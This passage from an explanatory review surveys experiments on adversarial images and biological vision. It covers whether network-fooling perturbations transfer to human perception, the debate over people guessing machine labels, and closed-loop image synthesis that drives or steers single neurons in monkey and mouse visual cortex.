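People answered "dog" more often for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" than for one perturbed towards "cat". This is the experiment's best evidence that the perturbations carried some information about the target class. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, suspected that people might confuse cats and dogs simply because the two look alike in a brief flash. That could explain many errors on photographs of cats and dogs, but not the difference between the aeroplane images.

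When the correct answer was available, most people made more errors on adversarial images than on either control. Participants could take part with more than one pair of classes, so the 38 people produced 91 sets of results:

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than on flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 (83%) | 22 (63%) |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 (79%) | 16 (67%) |
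| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 (66%) | 23 (72%) |

If only the amount of noise mattered, about half the participants would do worse on adversarial images than on flipped ones. The difference between the two conditions was significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), estimated the increase in errors over the flipped control at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), with a standardised effect size of 0.66. The test probably somewhat overstates the certainty of the result, because many of the 91 sets came from the same people.

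Given the same pictures, the two test networks were right on 85% to 95% of flipped images but only 6% to 17% of adversarial ones. The perturbation reversed most of the networks' answers but changed fewer than one in ten of people's.

Veerabadran and colleagues also list weaknesses in the original design. The perturbation budget was larger than attacks on machines normally use. Participants had only two buttons, so they couldn't report seeing a third thing. And a perturbation that lines up with the photograph may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one covers less important parts. The aeroplane condition addresses this last objection better than the flipped control does, but it doesn't show how much of the 4 to 9 points came from covering those parts.

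The experiment also did not establish which parts of the method mattered. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that both the ten networks and the retinal layer were important, because one cat picture looked less like a dog when they left either out. The later work found no reliable large benefit from the retinal layer. Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that the perturbations seemed to work by breaking up some edges, sharpening others, altering textures and exploiting dark areas, but they ran no controlled tests of these patterns.

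### Why the pictures appeared so briefly

The short display was partly meant to make small effects measurable. With plenty of time, nearly everyone recognises a cat, so a slight pull towards "dog" would not change their answer. At 63 milliseconds people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a slight pull can change the answer in some uncertain cases.

The other reason is that a brief picture followed by a mask leaves little time for feedback in the brain. The networks in the experiment were feedforward, meaning that signals pass through them once, from input to output. The visual cortex also has many connections that carry signals backwards and sideways, and these take time to act. Many researchers think that with little feedback the brain works more like a feedforward network, which should make transfer more likely.

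Both choices made an effect easier to find, which is reasonable in a first test, but they make it hard to say what happens in ordinary viewing. Even a quick glance usually lasts longer than 63 milliseconds, and no burst of random patterns follows it. The sceptical NIPS reviewer called the time limit a strong assumption for this reason. Another reviewer suggested testing people at different time limits, which would have shown how fast the effect fades.

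The 2018 evidence on longer viewing was limited. In slides for a talk that September, Elsayed and colleagues showed an altered picture of a spider that four of six people called a snake after a brief look. None of 13 people called it a snake when they could look for longer. They concluded that the transfer from models to people "mostly vanishes" with long presentation. But this comparison used a single striking picture, and the long-viewing figure came from an email survey after the experiment.

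Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit on a larger group of 50 people recruited online. Participants made errors on 13.5% of adversarial images, compared with 8.9% of controls. Some of the effect therefore remained, but the researchers accept that the perturbations may have caused it by covering important parts of the picture. In their other 2023 experiments, they used longer viewing times and much smaller changes, and found a weak but consistent bias.

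If people do resist these images when they have time, feedback may make human vision more robust in general, and engineers could try to copy it. Or people with unlimited time may still be vulnerable to different images, which can't be found using a feedforward network because it is too unlike the brain. The 2018 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The second would be a safety concern, because a better model of human vision could then produce images that mislead people in ordinary viewing.

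Elsayed and colleagues raised the concern that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Their evidence covered only images of animals and vegetables, and judgments of character may not respond to such changes in the same way.

### Can people guess a machine's mistakes?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) took images that other researchers had made to fool networks, without regard to human vision, and asked people to guess how the networks had classified them.

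Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments on adversarial images. In most of them, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to the pictures and asked them to work out what those answers were. Many of the pictures were fooling images, which are made without starting from a real photograph. A network might confidently label a pattern of crossed red lines "baseball", or a patch of coloured static "robin". Others were handwritten digits, photographs or computer-rendered objects with visible alterations.

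In the first experiment, people saw a fooling image with two labels, the machine's and a random one. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time. Random labels can be easy to rule out, since an orange-yellow blob suits "bagel" better than "pinwheel". The next experiment therefore paired the machine's top label with its second-ranked label, such as "bagel" with "pretzel", and 91% of participants still scored above chance. In another version, the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine and offered 48 labels, and 90% of people scored above chance. The researchers concluded that people and networks use at least some of the same features when they match an image to a label.

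Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of people above chance says little about how often they agree with the machine. Someone who matches the machine on 2 of 48 images counts the same as someone who matches it on all 48. They went back to the data and calculated average agreement for each experiment:

| Images | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected by chance |
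|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, guessing the machine's label | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 8 images for each label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
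| Photographs with a small altered patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with an altered texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The experiments with 48 labels show the problem most clearly. A blindfolded person choosing at random would match the machine on one image on average. The chance of no match at all is $(47/48)^{48} \approx 0.364$, and the chance of exactly one is about 0.372, which leaves 0.264 for two or more. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule,

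$$0.264 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.372 \approx 0.45$$

so 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the machine. The real figures of 88% and 90% are well above this, so the agreement was genuine. But it was small. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the machine on half the images or more.

A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, had made a similar criticism the year before. It counted only people whose scores were statistically distinguishable from chance, which cut the 91% in the second experiment to 31.3%. That test is strict when each person sees few images, so it probably understates the agreement. The post also found that participants in the digit experiment tended to answer "8" regardless of the machine's label, which makes that experiment weak evidence of shared perception.

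### How the answer options change the result

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour or rough shape. If so, agreement with the network should fall when every option fits the picture about equally well. One fooling image contained a bright orange curve, and the network classified it as a volcano. The researchers offered "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can include something orange and curved. They did the same for nine other images.

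With these competing labels, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. A separate group who saw the same images with random labels agreed 49.8% of the time. The network chose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, including the competing ones, and was more than 99% confident in its answer.

Agreement between people and the network also depended on which images the experimenters picked. When they replaced each image with the least convincing one for the same category, agreement fell below chance, though the network was just as confident in the replacements. In another experiment, they generated new static-like images and asked people which of three contained a given object. People performed at chance and did not do reliably better on any single image.

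The competing labels were chosen to be hard. In the first experiment, the researchers picked them by their own judgment. In a later one, they asked 20 people what each image looked like and used the replies as a guide. Labels based on what people said they saw are bound to draw votes away from the network's label, so neither 28.5% nor 74% is a neutral measure of agreement. The gap between the results for easy and hard options still suggests that the images narrowed people's choice to a group of similar-looking things, while the network settled on one.

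Zhou and Firestone had conceded that people probably wouldn't see a gibbon in the altered panda, and that their participants were unlikely to have truly recognised most of the images. They argued that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but a network has to pick a label, and its label can't show the difference. They attributed failures on panda-type images largely to the limits of human eyesight. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail when someone visibly changes an object's colour or pose.

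### What the three designs can show

Zhou and Firestone's task can show that an image contains features people associate with the machine's label, but people can correctly guess that a machine labelled some static "robin" without mistaking it for a robin themselves. Even the "What is this?" version made people choose from a list, so it can't show that anyone would have thought of the label unprompted. The experiments by Dujmović and colleagues can show how far agreement between people and machines depends on the images and answer options. Most of their pictures were abstract patterns with no original object to misperceive, so the results can't show that people are insensitive to adversarial perturbations in general.

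Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbing a photograph changes people's answers about it. Participants named objects rather than predicting a machine's answers, and by using flipped perturbations as a comparison, the researchers could detect a shift of a few points. Dujmović and colleagues accept the result but stress that the effect is much smaller than the effect on networks, and they think superficial features could explain it.

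The two groups disagree most directly about transfer. Elsayed and colleagues had expected images that fool many networks to affect people too. Dujmović and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks had labelled the same way. When given competing options, people chose that label less often than chance. Agreement among networks therefore did not predict what people would see in an abstract pattern. In the 2018 study, the researchers had instead added perturbations to real photographs and fitted them to a model of the eye, but these still changed only a small share of answers.

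## Images that drive single neurons harder than natural ones, from 2019

The experiments on people recorded button presses, so they couldn't show what an adversarial image does inside the brain. In 2019, three groups designed images to strongly activate particular neurons in monkeys and mice, then recorded the neurons' responses as the animals viewed them. All three found images that produced more activity than the natural pictures they had tried.

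In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used XDream, the gradient-free search with a genetic algorithm. They guided the search with live recordings from monkey IT, so they needed no model of the neuron. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, instead fitted an encoding model to sites in monkey V4 and searched for images with high predicted responses. Walker and Sinz did the same for mouse V1 in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019).

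### XDream: evolving an image from live firing

Ponce and colleagues recorded from IT in six macaques. The monkey looked at a dot on a screen and received drops of water or juice for keeping its gaze there, while pictures appeared over the receptive field of the chosen neural site. The pictures came from a generator that had learned from more than a million photographs and turned a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour image. The loop worked as follows:

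1. The algorithm starts with 40 codes, which the generator turns into blurred grey textures.
2. The monkey sees each image once, for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds.
3. The computer counts the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears and subtracts the background rate. The result is the image's score.
4. The 10 codes with the highest scores go into the next generation unchanged.
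5. The algorithm makes 30 new codes by mixing pairs of existing ones, with one parent contributing three quarters and the other a quarter.
6. It adds a random amount to about a quarter of the numbers in each new code, and the loop returns to step 2 with the new set of 40.

Codes with higher scores are more likely to become parents in step 5. If $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which image $i$ scored above the average of its generation, its chance of selection is

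$$p_i = \frac{e^{0.5 z_i}}{\sum_j e^{0.5 z_j}}$$

An image two standard deviations above average is therefore $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to become a parent as an average one. This mild preference is useful when each score comes from a single noisy response.

A search ran for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 showings of synthetic images, and took one to three hours. In each generation the experimenters mixed in 40 showings of reference pictures, such as faces, body parts, places and line drawings. If the response to these had also risen, it might have meant that the recording itself had changed.

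In one experiment, a neuron at first responded less to synthetic images than to the reference pictures. Its response to the synthetic images then rose by about 52 spikes per second, while its response to the reference pictures fell by about 16. The final image showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown shape with dark spots. Searches on other days produced similar images. When the experimenters tested the same neuron with 2,550 natural images, five of the ten that produced the strongest responses showed a monkey's head and torso.

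Firing rose significantly in 45 of 46 searches. The average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across the monkeys, while the response to reference pictures changed by between −11 and +9. The advantage over natural pictures was less consistent. Ponce and colleagues compared the strongest response to any evolved image with the strongest response to any reference picture. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 searches, and the response to the evolved image was stronger in 24 of those.

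The method also works on groups of neurons. When the score was the average response across an array of up to 32 sites, firing rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the sites in three monkeys.

The experimenters moved, resized and rotated evolved images and photographs shown to two monkeys. Each recording site's ranking of the photographs stayed fairly stable, but its ranking of the evolved images changed more. The advantage of an evolved image may therefore depend on where it appears and how large it is.

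### Stretch and one-hot control in monkey V4

Bashivan and colleagues tested their model by using it to control V4 activity. If a model captures how V4 works, it should produce images that put V4 into a chosen state. They fitted the model to groups of 5 to 40 neurons at a time, according to Medical Xpress (2019). They then synthesised images for two goals.

The first, "stretch" control, was to push one site beyond its natural maximum. If $r_i(x)$ is the measured response of site $i$ to image $x$, and $N$ is the set of natural images tried, the aim is an image for which

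$$r_i(x) > \max_{n \in N} r_i(n)$$

The synthetic images drove most neural sites harder than natural images did. Medical Xpress reports an average gain of about 40% over natural images like those used to build the model.

Stretch control does not limit activity at other sites, so an image could meet the goal by exciting every neuron in the area. The second goal, "one-hot" control, was to raise activity at one site while keeping all the other recorded sites at their resting level. This is harder because neighbouring sites often have overlapping receptive fields, so the same part of the image affects several of them.

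To find such an image, the search needs a score that rewards activity at the target and penalises it elsewhere. A simple score of this kind would be

$$f(x) = \hat{y}_i(x) - \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{j \neq i} \hat{y}_j(x)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is a predicted response, $m$ is the number of other sites and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one image raises the target to 60 spikes per second and the others to an average of 50, and a second image raises them to 50 and 10. With $\lambda = 1$, the first image scores 10 and the second scores 40, although the first drives the target harder.

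For most of the neurons tested, the images raised the target neuron's activity with little increase in the surrounding ones. Bashivan and colleagues describe the control as "not yet perfect", and some unwanted activity remained at sites whose receptive fields overlapped with the target's. The result is still stronger evidence of precise control than just driving a neuron harder than natural images do, because a bold or high-contrast picture would not isolate one site.

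The model was much less accurate for synthetic images than for natural ones, but it could often still find an image that worked, because control depends on predicting the direction of a change in response more than its exact size.

### Inception loops in mouse V1

Walker and Sinz recorded from more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice. They measured firing indirectly, using a microscope to record the glow of a protein in the neurons that lights up when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires.

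On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each. These 6,000 showings lasted half a second each and took about an hour and a half in total, including the gaps. Overnight, the researchers fitted a model and synthesised the images. On the following days, they found the same neurons again under the microscope and showed the mouse the new images.

Walker and Sinz trained a small network from scratch on the mouse's own responses, whereas the usual approach is to start with a network trained on photographs. Three layers extracted features shared by all the neurons, and each neuron had its own readout. The model also corrected for pupil size, running and eye position, since mice can't easily learn to hold their gaze still. It reached 77.8% of the accuracy possible given the noise in the recordings.

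The researchers synthesised images for 150 neurons per mouse, choosing neurons that responded reliably and whose responses the model predicted well. They began with random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the predicted response, blurring the picture between steps. To make the result depend less on any one network, they averaged the gradient over four separately trained copies. They gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast before showing them.

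They then compared each neuron's response to its synthetic image with its responses to several alternatives. One was the best image according to a simple linear model. Another was the best Gabor pattern, a small patch of blurred stripes that textbooks describe as the ideal stimulus for V1. A third was a patch from a natural image. They used their predictive model to screen 5,000 new photographs and picked the best patch for each neuron, cut to the same size and position as the synthetic image.

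| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the synthetic image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image from a linear model | 750 | 569 (76%) | 228 (30%) | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 (87%) | 93 (62%) | 2 |
| Best natural patch | 150 | 114 (76%) | 52 (35%) | 11 |
| Photograph containing that patch | 150 | 102 (68%) | 62 (41%) | 11 |

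The last three comparisons come from a single mouse. The synthetic images had a clear advantage over Gabor patterns and a smaller one over natural patches. For 87 of the 150 neurons (58%), responses to the synthetic image and the best natural patch did not differ significantly.

A neuron also generally responded more to the image made for it than to the images made for the other 149. This is a weaker form of selectivity than one-hot control, because Walker and Sinz did not try to suppress the other neurons' responses. The model's predictions for the synthetic images had an average correlation of 0.68 with single responses.

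Many of the synthetic images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, which are more complex than the edges and stripes that researchers had expected in V1. The best natural patches often looked very similar to these images. The search had evidently found features that occur in ordinary scenes and combined them somewhat more effectively.

### What each method needs

XDream runs a new search for every target, while an encoding model uses the same recordings for all of them. In one mouse, the 6,000 image presentations before the final test amount to 40 for each of the 150 chosen neurons. An XDream search can use 10,000 presentations of synthetic images for one site.

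| | XDream in monkey IT | Stretch and one-hot control in monkey V4 | Inception loops in mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search raises | Measured spikes | Predicted response | Predicted response |
| Showings needed to find the image | Up to 10,000 for one target | One set of natural images for all sites | 6,000 for all neurons |
| Needs an accurate model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on the picture | Only what the generator can produce | No generator | No generator, but blurring favours smooth images |
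| Can it hold other sites down? | Possible with a different score, but not tried | Yes, in part | Not tried |

Relying on a model has a drawback, which Ponce and colleagues measured at two sites in one monkey. They fitted a model to the sites' responses to natural images, then synthesised images to increase the responses it predicted. They showed the monkey these images alongside ones that XDream had evolved for the same sites.

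The evolved images produced significantly stronger responses. The model had overestimated the responses to its own images and underestimated those to the evolved ones. The result held whether the model-based search adjusted pixels or used XDream's generator, so the generator doesn't explain the difference. But two sites and one simple model are weak evidence against model-based search in general. Later comparisons of models as controllers show that the choice of model matters a lot.

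XDream is vulnerable to noise because it scores each image from a single response. Recording sessions are too short to explore this thoroughly, so Xiao and Kreiman tested the method on artificial units with random variation added. They assumed that spike counts follow a Poisson process, in which a count with mean $n$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. If an image evokes 20 spikes on average, the count varies by about $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 22\%$ between showings, and if it evokes 5, by about 45%.

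When a good image evoked about 20 spikes, XDream still did better than random photographs in four of the five network layers tested. The exception was an output layer, where units are highly selective. Even at 5 spikes, it found images that drove around half the units outside that layer harder than any of 1.4 million photographs did. Two other search algorithms beat XDream's genetic algorithm in some layers without noise, but lost that advantage with noise.

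Without noise, XDream worked on a wide range of units. Xiao and Kreiman tested it on 100 units in each of four layers in seven networks, and in 26 of the 28 layers its images generally drove units harder than the best photograph did. Changing the random starting point usually changed the final response by less than 10% but led to a different picture, so a unit can have many "best" images that drive it about equally hard.

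Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining a predictive model with live recording. Once fitted, the model can evaluate unlimited images, and live recording can correct it where its predictions fail.

### How the choice of generator limits the search

XDream's original generator, DeePSim, tends to produce swirling, textured pictures without complete objects. Some of the images in the 2019 experiments also contained the same odd patch to the right of centre. This patch appeared in simulations too, and it came from the generator regardless of the target.

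Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested the generator's influence directly by running two searches side by side for the same site. One used DeePSim and the other used BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures centred on an object. The monkey saw images from both mixed together, so any drift in the recording affected both searches equally.

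Wang and Ponce kept 154 paired searches from two monkeys. They counted a search as successful if firing in two consecutive rounds was significantly higher than in the first two rounds.

| Area | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 (97%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 (63%) | 65 of 106 (61%) |

Searches with DeePSim found images that drove these V1 sites much harder than any found with BigGAN. A researcher who had only BigGAN might have concluded that no such images existed. BigGAN was also much worse at reconstructing arbitrary photographs, because it tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

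In V4, when both searches succeeded, DeePSim's final images reached 90% of the site's highest response on average, compared with 78% for BigGAN's. In posterior IT, both reached 82%, but BigGAN got close to its maximum in about 18 rounds, compared with 22 for DeePSim. These figures compare the searches with each other and with their own starting points, so they don't measure how often either beat the best natural image.

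The two generators could produce very different pictures for the same site. At one site in posterior IT, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass. The creature's neck had a similar curve, and the site responded about equally to both images. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image could easily have concluded that the site responded to birds.

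Wang and Ponce argue that many sites in posterior IT respond to local features like this curve, which can occur in many objects. The overall evidence supports this, but the effect is small. On one measure, the similarity between the two images averaged 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites. The two generators also differ in size, design and training, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

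In posterior IT, DeePSim images produced more firing than BigGAN images between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, while BigGAN images produced more from 110 milliseconds onwards. The algorithm scored each image by the average firing it produced from 50 to 200 milliseconds, so a shorter or later window could have favoured different images.

A search may also stop before it reaches the best image its generator can make. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) had found smooth, bell-shaped tuning around evolved images, meaning that firing fell as the picture changed away from a peak. In 2026 they altered the final BigGAN images step by step along many directions in the latent space. Of the directions that affected firing, 52% showed a peak and 12% a steady slope after searches that had raised firing strongly, compared with 25% and 36% after weak searches.

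A steady slope means that firing was still rising at one end of the range tested, so the search had probably stopped before reaching a peak. Even a peak is only the best result among similar images that one generator can produce, and a different generator might reach a higher one.

### Neurons with a preferred and a suppressing feature

Many visual neurons fire steadily even when the screen is blank, and some images push their firing below that resting rate. Searching only for the images that produce the highest response misses this suppression.

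More recently, researchers recorded from 453 neurons in monkey V1 and 394 in V4, and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose responses their encoding models predicted well. For each neuron, they searched for the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses, both by synthesising images and by screening more than a million photographs.

About 71% of the V1 neurons and 82% of the V4 neurons responded in a graded way to most images, instead of staying nearly silent except when shown a preferred image. The researchers acknowledge that the dividing line was arbitrary, because the neurons formed a continuum. For the graded neurons, the images predicted to produce the weakest responses resembled one another about as much as those predicted to produce the strongest. In V4, for example, one set of contours, colours or textures might raise a neuron's firing while a different set reduced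 it.

Existing recordings supported the predictions. Of 75 test photographs, the one the model ranked lowest for a graded neuron generally reduced that neuron's firing below its resting rate. However, the researchers checked their synthetic suppressing images only against other models, so the work did not show that a designed image could suppress a neuron more than photographs can.

The two features also leave much of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. For graded V4 neurons, an image's similarity to the most and least activating photographs accounted for 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4% for randomly chosen photographs. The researchers found the same kind of neuron in mouse V1 and two neighbouring visual areas.

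Neurons in the same area share features, which affects how selectively an image can control one of them. A photograph that strongly excited one neuron tended to excite many others in the model and could suppress some. An image designed to stretch one site will therefore usually change activity at others. The same property might make one-hot control easier, since an image could include features that suppress the target's neighbours.

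### Does "beyond natural" depend on the pictures tried?

A neuron's natural maximum is only the strongest response to the natural pictures that someone has shown it. The gain of a synthetic image $x^*$ over a set of natural images $N$ is

$$g = \frac{r(x^*)}{\max_{n \in N} r(n)} - 1$$

Adding pictures to $N$ can raise the denominator but never lower it, so the gain can only shrink or stay the same.

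For the artificial goldfish unit, the evolved image's gain depends on how many photographs it is compared with. The evolved image scored 72.42, while the best of 10,000 random photographs scored 30.67 and the best of all 1.4 million scored 40.55. That is a gain of 136% over the smaller collection and 79% over the larger one. Comparing with the smaller collection exaggerates the gain, but the gain is still large after an almost exhaustive search.

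Researchers cannot show a living neuron a million photographs, and Ponce and colleagues used reference sets of 108 or 2,550 images. One site responded slightly more to photographs of a member of the animal-care staff, wearing a mask and gown, than to any evolved image. The difference was four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum. The monkey saw this person every day, and the evolved image looked somewhat like the person. If the reference set had not happened to include those photographs, the researchers would probably have counted the site as another that responded most to a synthetic image.

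Walker and Sinz went further and used their model to screen 5,000 photographs. The model predicted that only 0.04% of them, about two per neuron, would produce more than three quarters of the response to the synthetic image. But the screening may have missed the photograph that would really have worked best, which would make the synthetic image look better than it should. Matching the brightness and contrast does rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the synthetic images were just brighter or higher in contrast.

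The 2019 results therefore support only the claim that synthetic images often drive neurons harder than the best of a few thousand natural pictures, and that an algorithm can find such images within hours or days. Some untested photograph might do as well for a given neuron, but this matters little in practice to anyone who wants to produce a strong response, because they would still have to find the photograph.

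### What a higher firing rate leaves open

None of the three experiments measured what the animals perceived. Ponce and colleagues rewarded their monkeys for holding their gaze still, whatever the picture showed, and the mice had no task. An image that raised a neuron's firing might have looked vivid, strange or unremarkable to the animal, and the recordings can't show which.

The word "preferred" here describes a neuron's firing rate, not whether the animal likes the image. In John (2026), *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"*, Wang compares the closed loop to the way social media feeds learn which posts get the strongest reaction from each user. Both use responses to choose what to show next, but a recommendation algorithm scores what a person does, while XDream scores the spikes at one site over a fraction of a second. The experiments do not show that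 a monkey would choose to look at the evolved image for longer.

A strong response at one site may also have little effect on a decision, because recognising an object depends on the combined activity of hundreds of IT neurons. Activity at unrecorded sites may change at the same time. Xiao and Kreiman add that even a complete set of best images would not fully describe a neuron's function, because the images don't separate the feature that matters from the context it needs.

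IT sends signals to the amygdala, which is involved in processing emotions, and Bashivan told Medical Xpress that a good model of the neurons involved in emotional disorders might help to treat them. The V4 experiments did not measure emotion or any lasting effect, so they offer no direct evidence for this.

The results are also weak evidence about seizures. A photoparoxysmal response depends on many neurons firing together across a large area of visual cortex. The XDream images covered a patch only three degrees wide, and the score increased with the number of spikes, whether or not they were synchronised. Researchers have to give viewers a task and measure their answers to learn whether designed images can change perception or behaviour, as later experiments did with small changes to natural images.

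## Small image changes that steer neurons in monkey cortex, 2020 to 2025

The images that strongly drove single neurons in 2019 were newly made, and many looked like nothing an animal would normally see. From 2020, researchers instead made small changes to ordinary photographs, much as others had done to fool artificial neural networks. They chose the changes to alter the responses of recorded neurons, often several at once. This is harder than driving one site to its maximum, because the photograph already evokes a response and small edits leave little room to alter it. The results also matter more for ordinary viewing, since a slightly edited photograph can pass for an unedited one.

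### Human faces edited to resemble monkey faces

Some patches of monkey IT consist largely of neurons that respond strongly to faces. In *Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues tried to edit photographs of human faces so that these neurons would respond as they do to monkey faces.

Their encoding model started from a network trained to name objects, which they trained further on human and monkey faces. They then fitted a readout to the responses of 22 neurons in one animal, monkey P. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.70 with the neurons' responses to held-out images. For each human face, they searched for an edited image $x$ that minimised

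$$\sum_{n=1}^{22} \big(\hat{y}_n(x) - p_n\big)^2 + V(x)$$

where $\hat{y}_n(x)$ is the predicted response of neuron $n$ and $p_n$ is that neuron's average response to 300 monkey faces. The term $V$ penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The search therefore tries to match a whole pattern, in which some neurons fire more than before and others less.

Yuan and colleagues edited 40 faces at ten strengths. At the highest strength, the mean squared change in pixel values was 100, or a typical change of 10 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. By the same measure, human and monkey faces in their collection differed from one another by 7,000 on average, or about 84 levels, so the edited photographs stayed close to the originals.

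Three monkeys then looked at the pictures for 100 milliseconds each. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the neurons' responses to unedited faces to judge whether a response was more typical of a human or a monkey face. In monkey P, it classified 2.6% of unedited human faces as monkey faces, compared with 32% of the most strongly edited ones. For the edited faces, the figures in the other two animals were 35% and 38%, although the model contained no data from either.

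Other ways of editing the same faces caused far fewer errors. In monkey P, the error rate was 3% for random noise of the same strength and 7% for blending in a real monkey face. The researchers also widened the mouth and narrowed the nose by hand, copying changes they had noticed in the computed images. These edits produced an error rate of 1%, compared with 23% for computed edits of the same strength. Images designed to fool the network itself, without the readout fitted to neurons, caused no errors, so the recordings from 22 neurons had evidently supplied the search with information that the network alone lacked.

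A second classifier, which separated faces from other objects, still classed 98% of the edited pictures as faces in both monkeys tested. Yuan and colleagues also edited pictures of objects to evoke face-like responses, and succeeded with 20% of them in one monkey and 22% in another. Turning monkey faces into human ones worked less well.

### How monkeys and people judged the faces

Two other monkeys had learned to sort human from monkey faces by touching one of two buttons, with about 95% accuracy. Yuan and colleagues mixed the edited faces with ordinary ones, so that only one picture in 20 was a test. Each picture stayed on the screen for one second. The monkeys received rewards at random for the edited pictures, so they could not learn which answer the experimenters expected. People did a similar task online.

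| Tested | What the researchers measured | Edited human faces classed as monkey faces |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey P | Neural responses | 32% |
| Monkey R | Neural responses | 35% |
| Monkey B1 | Neural responses | 38% |
| Monkey B5 | Choice of button | 56% |
| Monkey O | Choice of button | 46% |
| People | Choice of key | 24% |

On unedited faces, the two monkeys at the touchscreen had error rates of 5% and 6%, and people had an error rate of 3%. The effect on people is notable because they had a second to look, whereas participants in the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues had 63 milliseconds.

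But the human figure for the strongest edits, 24%, comes from only four people. Of the 73 who finished the task, the researchers kept the 40 who were more than 95% accurate on ordinary faces, and each person saw only one strength of edit.

The monkeys' scores of 56% and 46% are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two buttons, so the animals may have been unable to tell what the pictures showed. Their answers varied widely from one edited face to another, which suggests that some of the pictures consistently looked like monkey faces to them. However, each monkey judged a given picture only one to eight times, so chance would also produce some of this variation. The results show that the edits disrupted the monkeys' judgments, but are weaker evidence that the animals saw a monkey's face.

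Yuan and colleagues then trained monkey O for a month on edited faces, rewarding it for the original label. They tested it each week on edited faces it had not seen in training. Its error rate on edited human faces fell from 48% to 27% after one week and to 10% after a month, compared with 5% on unedited ones. The procedure resembles the robust training of networks. The result, from one animal and one kind of picture, suggests that a viewer who gets regular feedback can learn to disregard this kind of edit.

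In March 2022 the researchers posted a revised version under a new title, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. They tried a range of methods for making such edits, and measured monkeys' neural responses and people's choices. Several methods changed how viewers categorised a picture while altering it much less than untargeted noise had to.

### Are the neurons more robust than a network?

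Many researchers believed that a network with brain-like representations would resist the faint perturbations that fool other networks, because people seemed immune to them. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this belief by using small image changes to disrupt the responses of neurons in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

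They needed a measure that applies to both a neuron and a unit in a network. One can ask how far the response moves under the worst change within a budget:

$$s_i = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \big| r_i(x+\delta) - r_i(x) \big|$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of neuron or unit $i$ to image $x$, and a larger $s_i$ means greater sensitivity. The researchers could search for the worst change directly in a network. For a neuron, they fitted a robustly trained network to the recordings, computed the worst change for that model, and then showed the monkey the original and edited images. The difference in the neuron's measured firing between the two is its sensitivity at that budget.

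In one case, researchers edited a picture of a dog until neurons that favoured pressure gauges responded as if it showed a gauge. Overall, the inferior temporal (IT) neurons were about as sensitive to small image changes as units in robustly trained networks.

The method probably underestimates the neurons' sensitivity. Researchers can search for the image change that most alters a network's response by using the network itself, but for a neuron they have to use an imperfect model. A better model might reveal changes that alter the neuron's response more, so the sensitivity found so far is a minimum.

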